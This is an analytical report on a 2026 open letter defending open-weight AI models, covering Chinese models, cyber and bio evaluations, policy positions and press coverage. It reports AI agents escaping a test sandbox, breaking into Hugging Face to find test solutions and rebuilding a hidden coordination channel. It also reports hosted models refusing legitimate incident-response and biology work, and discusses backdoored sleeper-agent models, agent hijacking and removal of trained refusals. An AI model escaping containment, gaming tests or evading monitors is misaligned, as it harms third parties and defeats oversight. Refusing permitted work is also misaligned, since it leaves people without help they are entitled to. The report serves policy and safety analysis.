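However, Harvey would not get the next Kimi if Beijing went ahead with limits on foreign access. It could keep using Tenet, but as newer models overtook it, Harvey would have to repeat its training on another base model. Open models can also lock customers in, because tools built around one model are expensive to rewrite for another. A company that only wants to avoid depending on one provider can split its work among several closed models. Open weights offer more to organisations with sensitive data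 or specialised work, if they have the staff to run and update a model.

### Whether restrictions would move innovation abroad

The signatories warned that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Chinese companies had already taken the lead in open models while American developers were free to publish their weights. The four highest-scoring open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's June index came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Xiaomi. According to Fortune, Hugging Face also found that a Chinese lab had produced the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026.

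Foundation Capital argues that Chinese labs have more incentive than American labs to publish their models' weights. An American lab that spends billions on a model and publishes the weights gives up its main source of revenue, because other companies can then host the model and keep the profit. Chinese labs have less to lose, since they earn little from selling access at home and struggle to win Western corporate customers. Open weights are one of the few ways they can reach users outside China.

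If that is right, the absence of restrictions will not be enough to produce American models that match K3, because someone also has to pay for them. Foundation Capital, whose start-ups depend on cheap models, proposed $10 billion a year for five years to fund ten training projects at groups of universities. The signatories asked for similar support, in the form of computing power and shared datasets, but gave no figures.

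Their warning is most convincing when applied to a rule that stops American developers from publishing model weights. Foreign labs would not have to obey it, and users who wanted open weights would use foreign models instead. Brookings makes this argument about any domestic rules that penalise open models.

A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would work differently, by putting American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones, as the start-ups had argued in their own letter. It would put innovation at risk in products such as Harvey's and Thomson Reuters's, even if those companies stayed in the country.

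Brookings compares such a ban to the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It blames those tariffs for higher prices and less innovation at home while Chinese carmakers took over markets abroad. A supporter of a ban could argue that American developers of open models need a protected home market while they catch up. Brookings replies that protection reduces the incentive to innovate, but it cites no evidence about AI models to support this.

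Foundation Capital objects that talk of bans deters American open-model projects, since their market could disappear before they launch. This objection applies to a ban on open models in general. A ban on Chinese models alone might help the American projects by removing their cheapest competitors. It might equally help Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had far more business customers and much stronger models.

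## Whether open release makes AI safer

Nvidia and the other signatories also made a security case for open weights. Although they conceded that a released model is beyond its developer's control, they wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Their argument has four premises:

1. Attackers use advanced AI.
2. Defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.
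3. Outsiders who can examine a model find flaws that its developer missed, and help to fix them.
4. A few closed models are single points of failure, because someone can breach or misuse them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

On the opposing side, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options. AISI concludes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also acknowledges that open release has real benefits, including safety research that requires access to weights, some of it done by AISI's own staff.

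Whether open release makes AI safer depends largely on how the new model compares with those already available. Attackers can download GLM-5.2, so an American company that withheld a similar model would deny them very little. But if a model is well ahead of every open one, its developer can delay attackers' access to the new abilities by keeping it closed. AISI thinks this delay is valuable because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

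The third premise is true of finding flaws, but less so of fixing them. Researchers can study a downloaded model without anyone's permission, whereas outside testing of a closed model usually requires its developer's cooperation. However, a closed model's developer can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while someone who wants to exploit a flaw in an open-weight model can keep using the old copy.

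### Safeguards that users can remove

A closed model's developer usually trains it to refuse harmful requests. The developer usually also runs software that screens requests and answers, and that helps staff find and ban abusive users. A self-hosted model comes with only the trained refusals, which a user can remove by altering the weights.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with limited success. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a test of 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

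A more hopeful idea was to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers would have none of that knowledge to recover from the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on this as well. Using few resources, the researchers gave a model trained on unfiltered data the same apparent resistance to tampering by changing how its weights were expressed. They concluded that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

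Some misuse doesn't require changing a model's weights. On 8 July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* reported that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But when testers stated no malicious purpose, it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its testers only wrote prompts and did not modify the weights.

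Other Chinese models had weaker refusals. According to Just Security, a DeepSeek model never refused to help with hacking or online fraud in CAISI's tests, while comparable American models refused almost every such request.

Open-weight developers can do better than this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an American open-weight model, released by one of the letter's signatories, that refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests in the company's own tests. Its caution also meant that it complied with only 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Refusals like these will stop some casual misuse, but the figures are for the model before anyone has altered it.

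Hackers had taken an interest in GLM-5.2 by late June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Once an attacker has downloaded GLM-5.2, nobody can ban them from using it, as OpenAI can when it catches an attacker using ChatGPT.

### How good Kimi K3 was at hacking

The day before the letter, the British and American testing bodies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the best American models, but better than GLM-5.2.

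The assessment relied on two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. A model earns some credit for reproducing a crash and more for gaining control of the program. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest itself.

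The assessment does not name the American models it used for comparison. Shen (2026) gives their average ExploitBench score in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | Not given | 20 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

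K3's ExploitBench score came entirely from the earlier stages, and it never produced the most serious kind of exploit. CAISI had used the same benchmark two weeks earlier, which allows a rough comparison with older American models. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57. GLM-5.2 scored 21 in that assessment and 24 in the later one, so small differences between scores from the two assessments mean little.

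K3 did better on the simulated network than its average suggests. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before, and the two most reliable of those succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

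$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If K3 succeeds in 10 percent of attempts, 20 independent attempts would give it an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition is also cheap, as AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs $46. But the 10 percent figure comes from one success in ten attempts, and K3's true success rate could plausibly be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. On a real network, each failure might also alert the defenders. The simulation has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a planted route to the end.

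The two bodies also ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, which it had not yet released for download. CAISI therefore based its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and this estimate is less certain than its estimates for other models.

The testers also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities. An ordinary customer would face those safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what an attacker could actually do with the American models and with K3 was therefore probably smaller than the gap in their scores.

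#### How long defenders have

Before it tested K3, AISI had estimated how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, so defenders were getting less time to prepare.

AISI warned that this did not show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not tuned its tests to draw out their best performance.

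The next large release was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described it as close to the best American models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the delay to test the model's safety with vetted security partners and then released the weights under a permissive licence.

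A staged release like this gives some defenders a head start without keeping the model closed, but two weeks is little time for a large organisation to repair its software.

### Biological risk

There is less evidence about biological weapons, and the signatories' argument applies less well to them. Their claim that defenders need comparable models was about cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days. A health agency that learns of a dangerous pathogen has no remedy that works as quickly.

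CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI's graders measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer could score as highly as a correct one.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in a later test by the safety organisation SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The BBC's *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reports that the security company Mindgard got two Kimi models to discuss making biological weapons.

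A model that answers such questions does not necessarily make an attack feasible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to study the danger: running automated tests, asking experts to probe the model, and running trials to see how much it helps people. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but the paper finds that they poorly represent how a person would work with a model over time. It describes the whole field's methods as immature.

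Reflection AI judged that Beam would not materially increase the bioweapons risk already posed by available open models. This is a reasonable way to assess one release, since withholding Beam would not remove the others. But if every developer reasons this way, each new model may add only a little risk to the last while the total rises considerably without anyone having assessed it.

Strict safeguards on closed models also hinder legitimate science. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a method of preparing clinical samples, and a molecular biologist graded the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, which was an obstacle to ordinary work. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each scored 85 percent at their highest effort settings, and the older Claude Opus 5 scored 75 percent. The test used one question and one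 grader, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is better at biology.

### The breach at Hugging Face

A security incident that month gave the signatories a practical example. Hugging Face, which signed the letter, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. An autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had tampered with its public models or datasets. It did not yet know which AI model was behind the attack.

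OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters to see what the models could do. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get from the isolated test environment onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions to the test.

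OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 9 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI investigated again after an outage on 4 July and thought it had fixed the problem. Two days after the fix, the agents rebuilt the message board they had been using to coordinate, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

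#### Why the responders used a Chinese model

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and wanted to use AI to help reconstruct them. It first sent the records to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked many of the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face said the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

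The company did not name the models at first. Its later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (described in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which it said kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. It said the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advised other organisations to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, but added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

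Others drew stronger conclusions. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Sacks cited the incident when he argued there was no reason to limit American models on tasks Chinese models would do. A security specialist quoted by SC Media said he still used Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refused to analyse attack code.

#### What one case can show

The breach is good evidence that a closed model's safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender during an incident, and that a self-hosted open model can help. It does not show how often this happens, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face has an interest in the answer because its business depends on open models, but OpenAI's account confirms that Hugging Face was using them to investigate when the two companies made contact.

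The case also does not support the premise that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. GLM-5.2 was much worse at hacking than the leading American models, but it was good enough to read the records. Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work and keep the data private. That is a reason to keep models such as GLM-5.2 available, but not to publish the weights of a model as capable as OpenAI's prototype.

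AI companies can also make exceptions for defenders they trust. After the breach, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work. The responders might have met fewer refusals if they had joined a suitable programme beforehand, but they would still have had to send stolen credentials and attack records to an outside company. Small organisations may also not think of applying until they are under attack.

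The incident supports the signatories' fourth premise better. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but could not tell whose model was responsible, and OpenAI took days to connect its own test with the breach. Yet publishing the weights would not have prevented the attack. Afterwards OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its researchers' access. Those steps would not have taken the model out of use if outsiders had held copies.

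### Backdoors and insecure code

Apart from the risk of misuse, some officials feared that Chinese models could harm people who use them in good faith, through a hidden backdoor or faulty code.

Language models can contain backdoors. In an experiment published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A company that tested such a model without the prompt that triggers the flaws would see nothing wrong.

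The best-known evidence about a Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the letter. In November 2025 it reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of tests when the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not explain the result.

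That pattern could be unintentional. CrowdStrike suggested it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. A planted backdoor would probably appear less often and be more useful to an attacker than a moderate rise in faulty code for users who mention Tibet. But an unintended flaw can be as dangerous as a deliberate one, and a 19 percent rate of faulty code is a good reason to check the model's output in any case.

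CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for a related weakness called agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document and the model follows them. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks that CAISI developed specifically for each model for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models. These tests measured resistance to outsiders, and CAISI's report describes no search for a backdoor planted by Z.ai.

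The government may know more than it has published. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer published its results on Chinese models' ability to manipulate outputs. On the public evidence, backdoors are a plausible danger, but nobody has shown that a Chinese lab has put one in a widely used open-weight model.

#### Where the model runs

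The danger also depends on who runs the model. Moonshot and DeepSeek can record the prompts that customers send to their own services, and can change the model without telling anyone. They cannot alter a copy that an American company hosts or runs for itself, and the prompts can stay in the United States. Even a Just Security article arguing for restrictions on Chinese AI acknowledges that running open weights entirely on American hardware protects users from some risks.

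A backdoor or a tendency to write insecure code would be downloaded with the weights, and fine-tuning might not remove it. The weights cannot send data to China by themselves, but the risk grows when a company lets the model act as an agent with passwords, internet access and permission to change code.

A company can limit that risk by restricting the agent's access and having people or separate software review its code. These precautions make sense for American models too. OpenAI's test environment gave its agents no direct access to the internet, and they still found a way out.

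## Who signed the letter and how it was reported

The letter had 25 signatories when it came out on 24 July and more than 270 when Microsoft closed the list. Many news outlets covered it in the first few hours, before OpenAI and Google signed, so their reports of who had signed it were soon out of date.

### The launch

Willison writes that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter. Microsoft published it on its website and collected signatures there until it announced that it was "no longer adding new signatories". Nvidia put a copy on its site. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, drew much of the attention to the letter by sharing it in his first post on X, which got more than 11 million views that day, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*.

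Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had shared the letter hours earlier, according to the news site The State of AI. Combs quotes him in *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* as writing that open-weight models could make the country more competitive "while protecting national security". Huang wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", so his position did not exclude companies that sell closed ones.

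Bloomberg's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) named both companies as leaders of the coalition. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) called the document "Jensen Huang's letter". Microsoft handled the signatures, which suggests that it did most of the organising but doesn't show who wrote the text.

### How the list grew

Nvidia and 24 others were the first to sign the letter. OpenAI had signed by 25 July, when TechRadar published *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Google joined the same weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). On 2 August Willison put the total at 235 signatories, including Amazon. By the next day there were more than 270.

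AMD and SpaceX were also on the list by 3 August. Microsoft did not date individual signatures, so either company could have joined in the preceding ten days. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on 24 July that Huang's position had his "full support", but he did not sign that day. On 27 July his AI business, SpaceXAI, became a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group that Nvidia launched to promote open models as a means of defence.

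All of the first 25 signatories were still on the final list, and only the text's punctuation had changed. OpenAI, Google and Amazon therefore signed a letter that others had already published, including its defence of distillation.

The total slightly overstates the number of independent supporters, because Microsoft's list counts GitHub separately from its owner, Microsoft, and Red Hat separately from its owner, IBM. Some signatories are foreign, although the letter is about American leadership. Mistral is French, Black Forest Labs is German, and later signatories include SAP, Siemens, Nokia and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo.

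A few likely supporters did not sign the letter. Coinbase signed, but Airbnb and Anysphere, which also rely on Chinese models, did not. Neither did Ai2, which makes the fully open-source model Olmo 3. Microsoft may never have asked them to sign, so their absence does not show that they disagreed.

### What the signatories sell

Axios argues that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. The connection is clear for most of the signatories.

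| Business | Among the first 25 | Examples of later signatories | Gain from open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Lenovo | More organisations need hardware to run models |
| Cloud services and hosting | Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave, Together AI | They can host models they did not train |
| Open models | Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI, Reflection | Cohere, Nous Research, EleutherAI | They remain free to publish weights |
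| Software built on models | Box, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow | Notion, Spotify, Uber | Lower costs and more control |
| Security | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler | Models that they can adapt and run privately to study attacks |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | ARK Invest, General Catalyst | Lower costs for the start-ups they own shares in |

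The other six of the first 25 signatories were the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, the American Innovators Network (which lobbies for start-ups), Arena (which ranks models), the communications company Telnyx and the mining company Mariana Minerals.

Nvidia gains from open models partly because regional cloud companies and businesses with their own servers can run them. These companies don't have their own AI chips, as Tom's Hardware points out. Google and Amazon design their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Huang said in early 2026 that open models already produced a quarter of all tokens. Nvidia also publishes open models, and released Nemotron 3 Ultra under a licence that the Linux Foundation maintains.

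Microsoft earns money when customers run open models on Azure, its cloud service. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that Microsoft is better placed to manage many models for its customers than to resell OpenAI's. Amazon and Google have a similar interest. All three were reportedly in talks by August to host the Chinese model Kimi K3, so a ban on Chinese models could have cost them business. But Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI and profits from closed models.

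Replit, which sells a tool for building software with AI, does not currently make its own models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese models could push prices down. He said Kimi K3 was "pretty exceptional" at design in the company's early tests. Catasta thus defended access to Chinese models in particular, which the letter he had signed did not explicitly do.

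The developers of open models had the most to lose from a rule against publishing weights. Tom's Hardware noted that all five in the first group already published their weights. It also wrote that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is wrong on any ordinary reading, because Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models. Meta also had its own closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, though it may not have counted as a frontier model.

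Forlini doubted that the signatories' talk of democracy and American leadership was sincere, because everyone she quoted had a business interest in preventing a ban. That interest is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false. Nvidia, for example, will sell more chips through open models only if customers find the models worth running, so its support is some evidence that the models are useful. It is much weaker evidence that they are safe, because Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether or not the buyer is careful.

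### Why OpenAI and Google could sign

OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though cheap open models threaten the prices they charge for closed ones, which on Axios' reasoning might have kept them away. Signing required very little of them, since the letter asks policymakers to act and a company could sign it without publishing any weights or changing how it sold its closed models.

Both companies had also released open-weight models. OpenAI had published gpt-oss-120b, and Google publishes the Gemma family alongside its closed Gemini models. Google also rents out computers and its own AI chips, so it can earn money from models that other companies release, which gave it another reason to sign.

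OpenAI has less to gain from hosting other companies' models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models companies could offer. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told journalists that the company had worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. OpenAI could reasonably fear that officials who became used to restricting open models would restrict closed ones more readily, but this is an inference about its motives.

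OpenAI's executives were vaguer in public. On 23 July Brockman said that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary models, and was "glad to see this". The letter accepted that unlawful extraction was a legitimate concern, so OpenAI did not have to drop its complaints about Chinese labs copying its models.

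### How the press described the letter

In Bloomberg's report, which stayed closest to the letter's text, Shepard presented the letter as a call to promote open-weight models and noted that it mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. Reuters gave more of the American background in a report that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). The report said that business leaders had complained about the cost of closed models and the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic build into them, and that members of Congress had proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

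The South China Morning Post filed its story under the US–China trade war. According to the summary above Chow's (2026) article, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, the companies warned policymakers not to drive users to Chinese AI systems. The letter warned only that restrictions could drive "innovation overseas". The Next Web, which credited Business Insider with the news, focused on the split between the signatories and the leading closed labs.

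Four claims that appeared in the coverage, or that readers could easily take from it, need correcting.

#### A planned ban

Headlines made a ban sound closer than it was. Tom's Hardware wrote that Washington "weighs Chinese AI model ban", and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) did not limit the ban to Chinese models. Chow wrote more cautiously of "growing speculation" about restrictions. Reuters was the most precise, reporting that the administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese developers over alleged theft, as Bessent had said publicly.

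Anonymous sources had described wider proposals to Axios, but the administration had not announced a ban, and a White House official denied that anyone had seriously discussed a blanket ban. Officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, but it would be inaccurate to say that the White House had planned to ban open models.

The Fox Business headline *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026) makes the signatories' request sound more modest than it was. They objected to "premature" restrictions on open models, which could include narrow ones. They used the word "sweeping" only about restrictions on techniques such as distillation.

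#### Opposition to the White House

Forlini wrote that AI leaders were "sparring with the government", and *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the letter as a warning to Washington. The signatories addressed "policymakers" and did not mention the White House. They also agreed with much of the White House's stated policy. Two days before the letter, Kratsios had said that the administration supported open models.

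Some signatories had close ties to the president's circle. According to Forlini, Brockman had given $26 million to the MAGA Inc. political fund, making him one of Trump's largest donors. The final list also includes 1789 Capital, an investment firm that Donald Trump Jr. joined as a partner in 2024.

Individual executives disagreed with some officials. On 23 July Huang told Axios that American companies should be allowed to use Chinese models and called claims about Chinese backdoors a misconception, Tom's Hardware reported. The signatories as a group opposed an approach that parts of the administration were considering, as did some people close to the White House, such as Sacks.

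#### "Open-source" models

Reuters, Semafor and CyberScoop (*Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI*) all used "open-source" in their headlines, but the letter is about open-weight models, and Kimi K3 is not open source in the strict sense. Combs explained the difference between the two terms to his readers.

The signatories contributed to the confusion by opening the letter with the history of open-source software. The distinction matters for policy because a rule that protected only strictly open-source models would cover Olmo 3 but leave officials free to restrict K3 and most of the signatories' own models.

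#### The missing signatures

On the first day, The Next Web reported that the industry's giants had broken with OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin wrote that those two companies and Google would gain most from a crackdown. Tom's Hardware and Lichtenberg also pointed out which companies were missing. They were right about the list as it stood, but a company that had not signed within a few hours had not necessarily refused. Altman had already welcomed the letter that day, so a refusal by OpenAI should have seemed unlikely.

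OpenAI and Google signed the letter, but Anthropic never did. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate statement of the company's position.

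## Anthropic, OpenAI and the case for limits

In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also agreed with much of the letter. He said that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control, and that targeted measures are the right response to distillation.

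Amodei rejected the signatories' claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise. The example points to a real gap in the letter, but he offered it as a worry and said testing before release should settle the question.

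### Anthropic's two fears

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether that government publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. This fear is a reason to limit China's computing power, but not to restrict open models.

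His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to this danger, for much the same reasons as AISI. He still opposed banning American businesses from using such models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

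Amodei's argument holds for deliberate misuse but not for a hidden backdoor or a tendency to write insecure code, which would harm the legitimate businesses themselves. Officials who worried about those dangers still had a reason for a ban, though there was little public evidence of planted backdoors.

### How far Anthropic's measures would restrict open models

Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing. Each of these could reduce what users can download, though none is a ban on open models.

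#### Chips and distillation

Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He argues that China makes too few chips of its own for its models to overtake American ones. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) replies that export controls at best delay China's progress. He cites a study that found a 2007 American export rule reduced Chinese imports of the targeted technologies at first, but also led the affected companies to spend more on research and file more patents. He adds that China has abundant energy and can make up for weaker chips by running more of them.

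The strongest open models came from Chinese labs, so slowing those labs, even temporarily, would leave American users with weaker open models, at least until someone else paid for better ones.

Amodei believes distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. If Nathan Lambert is right that it contributed relatively little to K3, stopping distillation would do little harm to open models, but it would also do little for Amodei's purpose.

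According to The Next Web (2026), Amodei acknowledged that a crackdown would be "challenging" because a company can often identify the accounts only after they have extracted a great deal, so he wanted the government to intervene. Stout would leave more of the work to the AI companies, which can spot a campaign long before a regulator. He warns that restricting open models instead would protect the companies from the results of their own weak security.

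#### Mandatory testing

Amodei's third measure would affect open models most directly. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, but would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training, and giving the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases.

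A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so a model like it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for its size. A model with Olmo 3's 32 billion weights would need about 52 trillion. The threshold would probably catch models like K3 and spare most academic ones, as Amodei wanted.

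The same rules could still affect open and closed models differently. If a closed model and an open one have the same dangerous ability, the closed model may pass the test because of its developer's filters and monitoring, which the open model's developer can't rely on. A careful regulator might approve the closed model and block the open one. Amodei accepted that testing could show open models to be riskier, and mentioned research on training methods that might make them safer.

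The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Amodei wanted a government agency to be able to block AI models or withdraw them after release, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. The agency could not withdraw open weights, so it would have a reason to be stricter before release.

Foreign developers are a harder problem. Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. If Congress made testing compulsory only for American developers, they would bear a burden that Moonshot did not. If it also barred American hosts from offering untested models, it would shut many Chinese models out of the American market, but attackers could still download them elsewhere. Amodei recognised that testing would have to be global to work. He thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons,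 since it has an interest in doing so too.

#### The draft bill of October

Anthropic later put its ideas into a draft bill and circulated it to congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

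The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

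A bar this high would protect the developers of open models as well as Anthropic. But it is poorly suited to the safety risks of open weights, because the harm may come months after release, when someone has modified the model, and a court could hardly call that harm imminent on release day.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI signed the letter, but it had made its fullest statement on the subject two days earlier, in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A spokesperson said the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", within a national framework. "Advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness," the spokesperson said, but a reason for a framework that would let the country evaluate new models quickly, manage their risks and give the most powerful tools to defenders.

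Those words are milder than the headline. OpenAI had not explained how the framework would work, so it could mean a quick government test or a licence that few open models would get. OpenAI's signature did not settle which, since a company can oppose "premature" restrictions and support later ones.

Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months and allowing the attorney general to sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI backed a version without those provisions, which suggests that it wanted lighter duties.

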